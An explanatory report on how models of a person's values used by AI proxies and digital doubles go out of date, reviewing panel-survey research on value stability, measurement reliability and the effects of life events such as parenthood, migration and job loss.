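# Keeping a Model of a Person's Values Current as the Person Changes

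## What a model of someone's values is and how it goes out of date

A model of a person's values, or value model, is a stored representation of what that person cares about, which a system uses to predict how they would judge a case or choose between options. A proxy is a system that uses such a model to speak, choose or act for the person. Both rely on past evidence, such as choices the person made, an interview they gave or a form they signed. Staleness is the part of the model's error that arises because some of what the person wants has changed since that evidence was collected.

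It is hard to tell whether a model of someone's values is wrong because those values have changed. People's answers also vary for other reasons, and the model may have been wrong from the start. Most technical work on learning preferences avoids this problem by assuming that preferences don't change.

### Four forms of value model

The easiest form to inspect is a preference model fitted to choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, at 60 pairs to a session. Eight features described each patient, among them the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and any past violent crimes. A model of one respondent is then a list of eight weights, β₁ to β₈, which predict a choice through a standard formula:

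log-odds of choosing A over B = β₁(A₁ − B₁) + … + β₈(A₈ − B₈)

Suppose the weight on children is 0.4, and patient A has two more children than patient B but is otherwise identical. The log-odds that the respondent picks A are then 0.8, which is a 69% chance. Anyone can compare the model's eight weights with a second set fitted a year later. But the model leaves out any consideration outside its eight features, however much it matters to the respondent.

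A language model given a personal history can work without such a list. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) describes two ways to build one. Developers can train a general model further on the person's own messages, essays and transcripts, or they can have it look up relevant passages in a store of the person's documents each time it answers. A simpler method is to put the whole record into the prompt. The experiment in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used such records. According to InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 about 128,000 characters of survey answers and test results for each of 1,784 people, which made it barely more accurate than 14 demographic facts did. GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model that has since been superseded.

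Another form, which many people acquire without meaning to, is an assistant's running memory, a set of notes that the assistant saves as its user talks (vegetarian, hates phone calls) and uses later. New evidence arrives all the time, which helps keep the memory current, but old notes persist until something overwrites them, and a short note seldom records how firmly the person meant it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) imagines a user, Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to disregard that and order something like a burger. A memory can hold both instructions without determining which one the assistant should obey.

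The last form is a written instruction, such as an advance directive, in which a patient states the treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. The person writes this model directly, so no one has to infer it from their choices, and it changes only if they rewrite it.

### What proxies do in 2026

The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) reports that Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an AI agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications to help him draft. He then opened it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can talk an idea through with it before they bring it to him. The article also describes a podcaster whose double holds about 100 conversations a day, and a start-up, Sensay, that plans to keep AI versions of departing employees available as consultants.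 Those versions will go out of date because the employees who could correct them will have left.

Some doubles don't contain a real model of a person's values. *AI CEO Clones Are Here* (House, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Customers Bank had an AI version of himself deliver prepared remarks on an earnings call, which only required reading a script. The job seekers' twins in *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) answer recruiters' questions about work history and go out of date much as a résumé does. Allaire's double comes closer to having such a model, since an employee consults it to learn what Allaire would think of something he has not yet seen. His old podcasts and memos record what he thought when he made them, which may differ from what he thinks now.

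An outdated model of someone's values matters more when a personal agent acts on it than when an assistant only talks. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) treats personal agents as a case of the principal-agent problem, the economists' name for the trouble that arises when someone acts for another person on incomplete information. When the model is out of date, the agent's information may have been good enough on the day it started work.

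Companies and researchers often call such systems "digital twins". Annoni and colleagues object to the name because, in engineering, a digital twin needs both a virtual representation of a physical system and a continuous stream of data about its changes. A car dashboard fed by sensors meets this definition, but even an exact three-dimensional model of the car doesn't if it is static. A language model is static once trained, so it offers what they call a "frozen snapshot" of somebody who keeps changing. They add that the label encourages grieving relatives and the families of incapacitated patients to trust the system more than they should.

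A model trained on personal text goes out of date more easily than one that looks up documents, since new documents can always be added. But people don't automatically produce data about their values the way a turbine's sensors produce temperature readings, so even an updated document store is only as current as the last relevant thing the person said.

### Three errors that look alike

Ruth is an invented person. She is 58, lives in a housing cooperative of forty flats and is tired of its monthly meetings. In the spring of 2025 she gave a long interview and answered 60 yes-or-no survey questions on topics such as rents, repairs, noise and new members. A supplier built a proxy from the interview and survey answers, and Ruth lets it vote for her. A year later she reads in the minutes that it voted against a levy to pay for a lift, though she would have voted in favour.

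The model may have been wrong from the start. Perhaps the interviewer never brought up access, and the language model filled the gap with what people of Ruth's age and income tend to think. Ruth may also answer inconsistently because the levy is a close call for her, so she might support it one day and oppose it a few days later. Or she may have changed over the past year and now put access ahead of cost. We can't tell from the minutes alone which explanation is right, and more than one may be.

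The cause matters because the obvious remedy, asking again and averaging the answers, has a different effect in each case. If Ruth wavers, averaging works because her lapses in one direction cancel her lapses in the other. If the survey itself is at fault, averaging does nothing to correct what the psychometrics textbook chapter *Reliability* calls "persistently wrong answers". If Ruth has changed, averaging her old answers with her new ones does harm because the result falls between her old and new values, at a position she never held.

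### Consistency and reliability

Test-retest consistency is how often a person gives the same answer to a question asked again after an interval too short for much real change. Suppose Ruth answers her 60 questions again after two weeks and repeats 51 of her answers. Her consistency is 51/60, or 85%, which is realistic. In an experiment where language models worked from interviews with 54 people, those people's agreement with their own answers after two weeks was 85.66%, according to 虎嗅网's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news report.

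A year later, Ruth answers the questions again and matches 42 of her original answers. Inconsistency alone would have left about 51 matches, so some of her views have probably changed. The shortfall of nine understates how many, because where she has reversed her view, inconsistency will still make her repeat the old answer about 15% of the time. Each reversal therefore lowers the expected number of matches by only 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, so nine missing matches suggest about 13 reversals. Of the 18 answers that differ, roughly 11 would be changes of mind and 7 would be noise. Another two changes of mind would be hidden among the 42 matches. This estimate assumes that Ruth is equally steady on every question, but Keswani and colleagues found people less steady on harder choices. It also doesn't show which of the 18 differing answers are changes of mind.

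A model can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. Ruth's 85% consistency implies that she departs from her underlying view on about 8% of questions at any one sitting. A model with all 60 underlying views right would then match about 55 of her answers, compared with the 51 that Ruth repeated after a fortnight.

Survey researchers use a related measure called reliability, which is the share of the variation in people's answers to a question that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. The simplest estimate correlates the same people's answers from two interviews. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* (Antoun and Cernat, 2026) points out that this assumes nobody has truly changed between the interviews and nobody remembers their earlier answer. With only two interviews, a correlation of 0.60 could mean that the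 question is poor or that people's views have changed.

A third interview can separate the two. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, used a method of this kind on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed the same people in 2006, 2008 and 2010. Writing r₁₂ for the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on:

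reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

stability from the first interview to the second = r₁₂ / reliability

The formula is based on the idea that noise affects each interview independently, so it lowers every correlation by the same amount, however far apart the interviews are. Real change accumulates, so it lowers the correlation between the first and third interviews the most. In the invented figures below, the first two interviews look the same in every row.

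| What is happening | r₁₂ | r₂₃ | r₁₃ | Reliability | Stability per interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Real change only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Some of each | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Hout and Hastings found a mean reliability of 0.88 for questions of fact, 0.69 for beliefs and values, and 0.66 for attitudes. Antoun and Cernat, using panel surveys from seven countries, estimated reliability at about 0.94 for factual questions and about 0.77 for self-assessments, such as satisfaction with life. Models of people's values therefore rely on the less reliable kinds of answers. At a reliability of 0.69, nearly a third of the variation between people's answers is random error, and a proxy based on one answer to each question, like Ruth's, does nothing to reduce it.

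The method assumes that the first interview gives no further information about the third once we have the second, which is a weakness for values in particular. Someone who leaves a view for a while and then returns to it breaks that assumption, and the formula will tend to count the temporary change as noise.

### The static-preference assumption

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, fits a reward model to preferences that people have stated and then trains the system to score well on it. The procedure doesn't require a record of when people stated those preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that most alignment methods, meaning methods for making AI systems act as people want, assume that preferences are static. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) still describes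 methods that adopt one set of values as a fixed target.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the assumption is reasonable for a system that deals with someone briefly. Their criticism concerns assistance over a long period, and it depends on the kind of change involved. Some changes come from learning. If Ruth opposed the levy because she thought the lift would cost twice what it does, then learning the right price changes her vote but not her values. A designer can handle this by aiming at what Ruth would prefer if she were better informed, while still treating her underlying preferences as fixed.

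That repair fails, they argue, where informed preferences themselves change "due to drift, volition, or transformation", because the new preferences are then no better informed than the old. They do not define the three terms at length, but the differences are easy to see in Ruth's case. By drift, she might come to care a little less about quiet and a little more about company each year, without ever deciding to. By volition, she might resolve to be less tight-fisted with her neighbours and practise until it came naturally. By transformation, she might take in an orphaned grandchild and find that she cares about things she could not have weighed properly beforehand. (Preference drift, in the broad sense, covers all of these: any lasting change in what a person prefers, gradual or sudden.)

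The three kinds of change have to be watched for in different ways. Drift doesn't start at a particular time, and Ruth may be the last to notice it. She can report a change she chose to make, if someone gives her a way to. A transformation can usually be dated, but her old answers are a poor guide to her values afterward.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a further difficulty. If people form their preferences partly through dealing with a system, the system helps produce the evidence it learns from. For example, Ruth, who no longer goes to meetings, may hear about the cooperative's affairs mainly from her proxy.

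### The order of the work

Whoever maintains Ruth's proxy needs to *expect* a certain amount of change, so they can tell when a gap between Ruth and the model is surprising. They need to *notice* such a gap when it opens, and then *confirm* it by re-elicitation, which means asking Ruth again, because a model that updates on every odd answer will end up tracking her inconsistency. Next they *decide* whether the change is legitimate, meaning that the model ought to follow it. A change that came from pressure or tampering is not legitimate. If the change is legitimate, they *update* the model, choosing how much weight to give the new evidence against the old, and *test* the result on answers that weren't used to build it. Finally, they *hand back control* to Ruth, who must be able to see and correct the values the proxy now attributes to her, and to take back her vote.

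## How much values and opinions change over the years

The best evidence on how much values and opinions change comes from panel surveys, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions repeatedly, sometimes for decades. Adults' answers change considerably from one interview to the next, but most of those changes don't last. Researchers disagree about how much lasting change there is, partly because they define change differently.

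### Two models of a changing person

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) gives two accounts of what happens when someone answers the same question year after year. Here y(t) is the person's answer on occasion t, and v(t) is whatever influences them at that moment, such as a news story, a conversation or a misread question.

Active updating: y(t) = y(t−1) + v(t)

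Settled dispositions: y(t) = U + v(t)

Under active updating, each answer starts from the last one, so any change carries over to the next answer. Under settled dispositions, the person has a fixed baseline, U, formed before the survey began, and influences move an answer away from it for only one interview. Suppose Ruth's support for spending on repairs is normally 3 out of 5, and a burst pipe raises it to 5. The best guess for next year is 5 if she updates and 3 if her disposition is settled.

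Neither model fixes the size of v(t). Somebody with a settled disposition may give very different answers each time, and somebody who updates may barely move, so the amount of change between two interviews can't show which model fits. Three interviews can. Kiley and Vaisey predict the third answer from the other two:

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and φ is the share of that prediction that comes from the second answer. If people have settled dispositions, both earlier answers are equally good measures of the same baseline, and φ is 0.5. If people update their views, the first answer adds nothing once the second is known, and φ rises toward 1.

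Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, whose panelists each gave three interviews, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. On 75 questions they found no evidence of updating. On most of the rest, φ was only a little above 0.5. One question with more updating than most was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 respondents, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of those changes were noise, about half, or 129 people, would repeat the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

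That count is too low because the 129 include some people who changed permanently. If x people changed permanently and the other 257 − x split evenly, then x + (257 − x)/2 = 147, so x is about 37, or 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey put lasting change at under 1% of people on most questions and at no more than 5% on any. Even if all those figures need doubling, lasting change over two years was rare.

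An answer from two years ago predicted a person's current view hardly better than an answer from four years ago. This is reassuring for anyone running a proxy on old interviews, but the test can miss real change. Measurement error pulls φ toward 0.5, which hides some real updating. If the whole population shifts by the same amount, α absorbs the shift. The test also can't distinguish a person who changes their mind for good between every pair of interviews from one who answers at random.

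### The dispute over lasting change

*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) uses a different method, structural equation modelling, which fits all three answers at once instead of predicting only the last. It analyses the same 183 questions separately in each panel, making 536 datasets, which the abstract describes as more than 500 questions. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of the datasets and active updating in 16%; the rest were unclear. Settled dispositions fitted better in all three panels for 69 questions. Active updating did so for only three, about reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars, which are habits and possessions more than values. Since the people and questions were the same as before, this result mainly removes the suspicion that the first statistical method had produced the finding.

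Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, challenged the conclusion with 428 measures from six longer panels in five countries. In Lersch's model each person has their own starting point and moves away from it along their own straight line, with noise around the line:

y(t) = starting point + yearly change × years + noise

According to Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, this model won on 297 of the 428 measures and settled dispositions on 112. Active updating won on none. The lasting changes were small, at about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years on average. (If that average sets rises against falls, individuals may have moved further than it suggests.)

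The two sets of results differ less than they seem to. Kiley and Vaisey also found some updating on 59% of their questions (108 of 183), and Lersch's model performed better on 69%. Both studies sorted questions into "some change" and "no change", and a longer panel makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose someone drifts by 0.03 standard deviations a year. Over four years they move 0.12, too little to distinguish from noise with three interviews. Over twenty years they move 0.60, and if the interviews continue every two years, the estimate of their yearly drift is also more than seven times as precise. A longer panel also covers more of the events that change people, such as becoming a parent.

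Edelmann and colleagues found less personal change on the questions that had been asked over the longest periods, which seems to contradict this explanation. But when they looked at one question at a time and dropped each person's final interview, they usually measured less change. It seems that the questions that stay in surveys for decades tend to be about things that change slowly.

Edelmann and colleagues argue that the useful question is how much people change, since almost everyone changes a little over enough years. They fitted a line to each person's answers over time, as Lersch did, for 609 questions from seven surveys. They then worked out how much of the lasting variation in answers came from people changing during the survey rather than from differences present at the start. The median share across questions was 9.4%, and the highest was 26%. Short-term fluctuation and error accounted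 for more than four times as much variance as personal change did. A revised version of *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, with 610 questions and more attention to change that doesn't follow a straight line, reaches the same conclusion.

A small share of variance can still mean a noticeable distance, because variance is a squared quantity. Suppose someone's underlying position moves in a straight line by d standard deviations over three evenly spaced interviews. The variance of those three positions around their midpoint is d²/6, so a share of 9.4% corresponds to a d of about 0.75. The real distance is probably shorter, since a line fitted to a few answers also fits some of their noise. The 9.4% is relevant to a sociologist studying why adults differ from one another, but someone maintaining Ruth's proxy wants to know how far Ruth herself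 will move. A change that explains little of the variation between people could still put her on the other side of a close vote.

### Basic values

The questions in these surveys mix values with opinions, habits and circumstances. Psychologists have tracked values separately, mostly with Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which sorts what people care about into ten broad goals: universalism, benevolence, conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, so that neighbouring goals tend to go together and opposite ones conflict. Universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature) lies opposite power. Researchers often merge the ten into four groups, one of which is conservation (security, conformity and tradition).

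Panel studies of these values usually report rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores at one time and their scores at a later time. It is high if the people who cared most about security in 2008 were mostly still the ones who cared most in 2020, even if everyone had come to care more.

*Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 people in New Zealand aged 25 to 75 for three years and called their priorities "highly stable". The exception was conservation among women, which was most stable at age 50 and less so afterward. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) used seven rounds of a Dutch panel from 2008 to 2020. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analysed two German panels, one of highly educated peace activists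 over 18 years and one of the general population over 26. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed Australian adults twice. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed high-school students four times.

| Panel | People | Time between interviews | Rank-order correlation |
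|---|---|---|---|
| Students aged 15–18 (Vecchione and colleagues) | 465 | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Australian adults (Lake and colleagues) | 2,875 | 2 years | 0.42 to 0.75, mean 0.55 |
| Dutch panel, successive rounds (Leijen and colleagues) | 1,599 | 1 to 3 years | mean 0.53 |
| Dutch panel, first to last round (Leijen and colleagues) | 1,599 | 12 years | 0.38 to 0.48, mean 0.44 |
| German peace activists (Smallenbroek and colleagues) | 242 | about 3.5 years | 0.48 to 0.69 |
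| German general population (Smallenbroek and colleagues) | 7,833 | 2 to 9 years | 0.32 to 0.72 |

The panels used different questionnaires, so small differences between them mean little. The two Dutch rows are the most informative because the people and the questions are the same in both. The correlation was 0.53 over about two years and 0.44 over twelve. If real change were the main reason for the low correlations, the extra ten years should have lowered the correlation far more, so noise must account for much of the gap between these correlations and 1.

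### From a correlation to a distance

A correlation of 0.60 doesn't tell anyone how far a person has moved, but with an estimate of reliability we can work it out. Suppose people's scores on a value correlate at 0.60 across two surveys, and the reliability of the measure is 0.80 both times. Dividing one by the other removes the effect of noise:

true correlation = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

If true scores are equally spread out on both occasions, with a standard deviation of 1, and their average hasn't shifted, the variance of individual change is 2 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.5. Its square root is 0.71, so a typical person's true score has moved up or down by about 0.7 standard deviations. If the changes also follow a bell curve, half of the people have moved by less than 0.48 standard deviations, and about one in six has moved by more than one.

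Both assumptions can be wrong. A correlation doesn't reflect a shift that everyone shares, and such shifts do occur. Among the German peace activists, the average conservation score rose from 4.67 to 5.16 over 18 years, or 0.38 of the initial standard deviation. Adding a shift of that size to the example would raise the typical movement from 0.71 to about 0.80.

The estimate of reliability matters even more. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites average retest correlations for values of 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years. If nobody's values change in six weeks, 0.75 is the reliability, and dividing 0.56 by 0.75 again gives a true correlation of about 0.75. Values would then move by 0.7 standard deviations within two years. But the two figures come from different groups of people, and the studies behind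 the longer interval looked at life transitions such as migration and childrearing, when we expect more change than usual.

The Dutch panel suggests slower movement. We assume that its seven rounds are each two years apart, that change builds up at a steady rate, and that noise stays constant. The previous section's method, which separates noise from change by how correlations fall over time, then gives a reliability of about 0.55 and a true correlation of about 0.96 over two years and 0.80 over twelve. A typical person would move by 0.27 standard deviations in two years and 0.64 in twelve. A movement of 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations therefore takes either two years or more than a decade, depending on how we treat noise. The Dutch estimate deserves more weight for a settled adult because it compares the same people throughout.

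Even so, it may be somewhat low. Leijen and colleagues included only people who answered in all seven rounds, 24% of those who started, and people who stay in a panel for twelve years may well lead steadier lives than people who leave. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used the same panel but kept everyone aged 25 to 70 with usable answers, 10,860 people. They too found that values changed within individuals, and more so among younger adults.

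### Whose values last longest

Age makes a clear difference. Over the twelve Dutch years, rank-order stability averaged 0.34 among millennials, who were about 21 at the start, and 0.43 among Generation X, who were about 37. It peaked at 0.47 among baby boomers, who were about 54, and was 0.40 in the oldest generation. There were only 106 millennials, so their figure is rough. In the German general population, most change happened between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties. Kiley and Vaisey found a similar pattern for political ideology and general trust in others, which showed some updating up to age 30 and none after. Most of their questions showed no consistent difference by age, though, and on eight, older people updated more. One of the eight was about whether aging parents should live with their children, which many people have no reason to consider when they are young.

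Edelmann and colleagues found that personal change accounted for a smaller share of lasting variation among college graduates than among everyone else on more than 80% of the US General Social Survey questions. They caution that graduates differ from other people in age, class and much else, so college itself may not be the cause.

A model of Ruth, who is 58, should therefore last longer than a model of her 22-year-old neighbour built on the same day. How long it lasts also depends on what she cares about most. Lake and colleagues estimated the stability of 20 narrow values at different levels of importance. For valuing wealth and resources, the ordinary correlation over two years was 0.57, but it was 0.25 around the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 around the 80th. People who cared a lot about wealth mostly went on caring, while the scores of people who cared little about it were less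 stable. Most of the other values showed the same pattern.

Lake and colleagues suggest that more important values are more stable because people act on them, and acting on a value strengthens it. Benevolence and security were exceptions, with no clear rise in stability as importance increased. The researchers suggest that social norms push almost everyone to act on these two, whatever their own priorities. The study also asked people to pick the most and least important items from short lists, a method that may measure strong preferences better than weak ones. The researchers argue against this explanation because stability rises steadily with importance, without the dip in the middle that such error should produce.

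The result changes how values compare with personality traits. Over two years, traits in this sample had an average correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.55 for values. Near the 80th percentile, the two were about equally stable, at 0.74 for traits and 0.77 for values. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, which used other value scales, found that values were nearly as stable as traits over three years without any such adjustment. For most values, then, a proxy should have the least trust in scores from a couple of years ago for the things a person cares least about, where a mistake also tends to matter less to them.

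### Age differences are not change

People older than Ruth are an uncertain guide to how she will change. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports on a survey of 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 in which older people put more weight on stability and younger people put more on openness and personal success. The underlying paper, *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025), more carefully calls these "age-graded differences". Each person took the survey once, so a 70-year-old may differ from a 30-year-old because of aging or because the two grew up in different eras.

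In the Dutch panel, hedonism didn't decline in any generation over twelve years, even though younger generations valued pleasure and comfort much more than older ones did. Predicting from that difference that people grow out of hedonism would have been wrong. A supplier that lowered Ruth's hedonism score a little each birthday would make her model less accurate.

The large survey is more useful for showing how broad categories can hide age differences. Within conformity, older people gave more weight to respect but less to behaving properly, and the two differences partly cancelled out in the overall score. The 20 individual questions explained about 12% of the variation in people's ages, compared with 4% for the four broad groups. If people change in the same uneven way that age groups differ, a model that stores only a conformity score could miss the change.

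### Asking people how much they will change

A simpler approach is to ask Ruth how long she expects her answers to hold, but she may underestimate how much she will change. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports a study of the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some were asked how much they had changed in the past decade, and others how much they would change in the next. People of all ages expected to change little, but people ten years older remembered changing a good deal over those same years of life. The paper concludes that people tend to think they have finished becoming who they are.

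Critics have questioned whether this is an illusion. The comparison relies on memory, and people may exaggerate how different they used to be. A forecast of no change may also reflect uncertainty about direction rather than a belief that one has stopped changing. People made their forecasts by filling in the questionnaire as they thought they would in ten years, and someone who expects to change but doesn't know in which direction does best to repeat today's answers. In the worked example above, people typically move by 0.7 standard deviations, but if the average and spread stay the same, the best forecast for anyone near the middle is still no change.

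Either way, "I don't expect to change" is weak evidence that a model will stay accurate. It would be better to ask Ruth how far her view might move in either direction, and better still to start from what panel studies have found for people her age on similar questions.

### What ages fast and what ages slowly

Answers go out of date fastest when the thing they refer to changes. Of the 183 questions in Kiley and Vaisey's analysis, the one about confidence in the leaders of the executive branch showed the most updating. φ was 0.95 in the 2008 to 2012 panel, during which Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush, and 0.57 in the next panel, which fell entirely under Obama. Respondents in the first panel may not have changed their standards at all, since the question came to be about a different president. Views on public spending and people's assessments of their own finances behave similarly. Ruth's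 opinion of her cooperative's treasurer will need checking whenever there is a new treasurer.

When people change a public commitment, the change tends to last. Someone who starts going to church or switches parties gains friends, routines or a registration that keep the change in place, while a private shift in ideology has no such support. Public changes like these are uncommon, but a model that isn't updated after one is likely to stay wrong.

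Views on gender roles, civil liberties and abortion, general trust in other people and religious identity are among the slowest to change. Edelmann and colleagues found that personal change accounted for almost none of the lasting variation on many such questions. That share can differ even between similar-sounding questions, and was 16% for confidence in the press but only 5% for confidence in religious leaders. In the Dutch panel, self-direction was the most stable of Schwartz's values over twelve years and power the least. Among millennials, however, self-direction was one of the least stable, so the ranking depends on age.

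Public opinion can change quickly even when few individuals change their minds. American opinion on both gay marriage and legalising marijuana shifted considerably in this period. Kiley and Vaisey found that many individuals had changed their minds about gay marriage, while the shift on marijuana came mostly from younger people replacing older ones. A supplier that adjusted its models to follow the polls would have misjudged most of its clients on marijuana, though it would have been right about some of them on marriage.

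## Life events that are a reason to ask again

A birth, a move abroad or the loss of a job is a good time to check a value model, even if the background rate of change suggests it is still accurate. Researchers have followed people through many such events and found some real changes in values, but the average change is usually small and its direction is hard to predict.

### Choosing an event or being changed by it

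People who have been through a life event often hold different values from people who haven't. This may be due to self-selection, in which people choose the event because of values they already hold, or socialisation, in which people take on the values that suit their new setting. If a person joined the police because she already valued order, a model of her values made before she joined is still right, and raising its score for order would count the same fact twice. But if police work changed her values, that model is out of date.

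In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014) looked for both effects in police trainees, university students and migrants. They tested for self-selection by comparing each group's values near the start of the transition with other people's, and for socialisation by questioning the same group again later.

The 39 police trainees, all from one English force, first answered in their second week. They already valued conformity and power more, and self-direction less, than other British people of their age. Nine months later, after they had worked with experienced officers, none of the ten Schwartz values had changed significantly on average.

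The researchers questioned 131 psychology students and 65 business students at the start of each of their three years. From the first month, the business students cared more about power, and the psychology students cared more about benevolence and universalism. These gaps didn't widen significantly. Another 107 people planning to study either subject showed the same gaps 8 to 11 months before their courses began, so early teaching can't have caused the differences.

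The 151 migrants had moved from Poland to Britain within the previous three months. On six of eight values, they already differed from people in Poland in the direction of British values. Over the next 18 months, their average score rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation for self-direction and a third for power, and their overall profile became more British. They had arrived valuing power even less than British people do, so the increase brought them closer to the British. Someone who knew only that British people value power less than Poles do would have expected a decrease.

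Bardi and colleagues suggest that values change more when an event alters more parts of life. A police trainee who loves independence can still pursue it at weekends, whereas a migrant has a new job, language, home and set of acquaintances. The idea is plausible, but comparing the groups provides only weak support for it. With 39 trainees, the study could reliably detect an average shift of about half a standard deviation or more, and both of the migrants' shifts were smaller than that. The trainees could have changed as much as the migrants without the study detecting it.

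### What would have happened anyway

The migration study also lacked a matching group of Poles who stayed home and answered the same questions over the same period. It ran from 2007 to 2009, during a financial crisis, so some of the change in the migrants' values might have happened wherever they lived.

Pop and David (2026) pooled 35 studies in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* Average changes associated with education ranged from 0.23 to 0.32 standard deviations across the four broad groups of values. Changes associated with the passage of time alone ranged from 0.28 to 0.46. The studies' results varied widely, and they covered different people and periods, so we can't simply subtract one figure from the other. All four groups of values also seem to rise together, which is odd because some of them conflict, so the figures may reflect the amount of change more than its direction.

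A better approach is to follow similar people who didn't have the event:

effect of the event = average change among people who had it − average change among similar people who had not

For example, if support for a policy falls by 0.05 among new parents and by 0.04 among similar people without children, the estimated effect of parenthood is a fall of 0.01.

In *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, Keskintürk (2024) used this method to estimate how marriage, the end of a marriage, a first child, a first job, unemployment and retirement affected 40 measures of political belief in four long panels from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Keskintürk weighted the comparison groups by sex, age, education and migration status to resemble the people who went through each of the six events. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median effect was 0.01. Of the 240 estimates, 43 were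 statistically significant, compared with about 12 expected by chance, so some effects are probably real. But even the significant ones had a median of only 0.03.

Keskintürk argues that studies with poor comparison groups, or with only two or three interviews, may have overestimated the effects of life events. But Keskintürk measured political opinions, which party loyalties may keep steady while other values change. In *Life events and personality trait change*, Haehner, Krämer and colleagues (2025) analysed ten events in seven panels with 196,256 people, and found that personality traits changed by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. Some changes came before the event. Conscientiousness, for example, was slightly higher two years before a marriage and fell back later, so a model built shortly before a wedding may reflect a temporary state.

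### Parenthood and work

Part of the difference between parents and other people comes from self-selection. PsyPost's *Mothers are less likely to endorse status related life goals* reports that future mothers already cared less about status before their first child was born. Research reviewed in *Implications of the Theory of Basic Human Values* found that people with positive attitudes towards children went on to have more of them within marriage.

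After a first birth, the clearest change is in people's views on how couples should divide paid work and care. Grinza, Devicienti and colleagues (2020), in *Entry into Parenthood and Gender Role Attitudes*, followed people in a British panel before and after their first child and compared them with people who remained childless. On average, women became more traditional and men didn't change. But mothers and fathers who had been progressive both became more traditional, while those who had been conservative didn't change significantly. The shift was larger where the mother had moved into full-time unpaid care or the family used no outside childcare. Grinza and colleagues think parents adjust their beliefs to fit arrangements they can't easily change, but say part of the shift could be reversion to the mean, since people who start far from the average have more room to move towards it.

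The pattern differs somewhat in other countries. According to the review by Grinza and colleagues, both sexes became more traditional in an Australian panel, while in an American one married parents became less egalitarian and unmarried mothers became more egalitarian. So knowing that someone has had a baby isn't enough to predict even this attitude.

Other effects of parenthood are weaker or slower. *Stability and change of spirituality following childbirth*, a small Swiss study, found no average change in spirituality among first-time parents. The University of Oldenburg's *Does the birth of a child change parents environmental concerns* found that university-educated Germans were more concerned about the environment than before they had children. It reports this increase only for parents whose children had reached primary-school age. Keskintürk found that some effects of parenthood on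 views about gender roles appeared only years after the birth. A single check in the first year could miss such changes.

Starting a first job had the largest effects in Keskintürk's study. Views on immigration and on opportunities for foreigners moved by 0.08 to 0.10, usually in a conservative direction, and trust in other people fell. The effects were mostly among people who started work young, so growing up may explain part of them.

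Evidence on job loss is less consistent. Petit (2021), in *Individuals' values over the lifecycle*, found in two British cohorts that people who had ever been unemployed later put more weight on conservation and much more on self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). But people high in self-transcendence were also more likely to become unemployed, so self-selection is a serious problem. Petit tries to separate self-selection from the effect of unemployment with a statistical model that relies on people's earlier values. Keskintürk found little average effect of unemployment on political views. Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle (2014), in *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*, found that values stayed consistent over nine years among people who often reported difficult circumstances, and suggest that steady values may have helped them cope.

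### Wars, attacks and lockdowns

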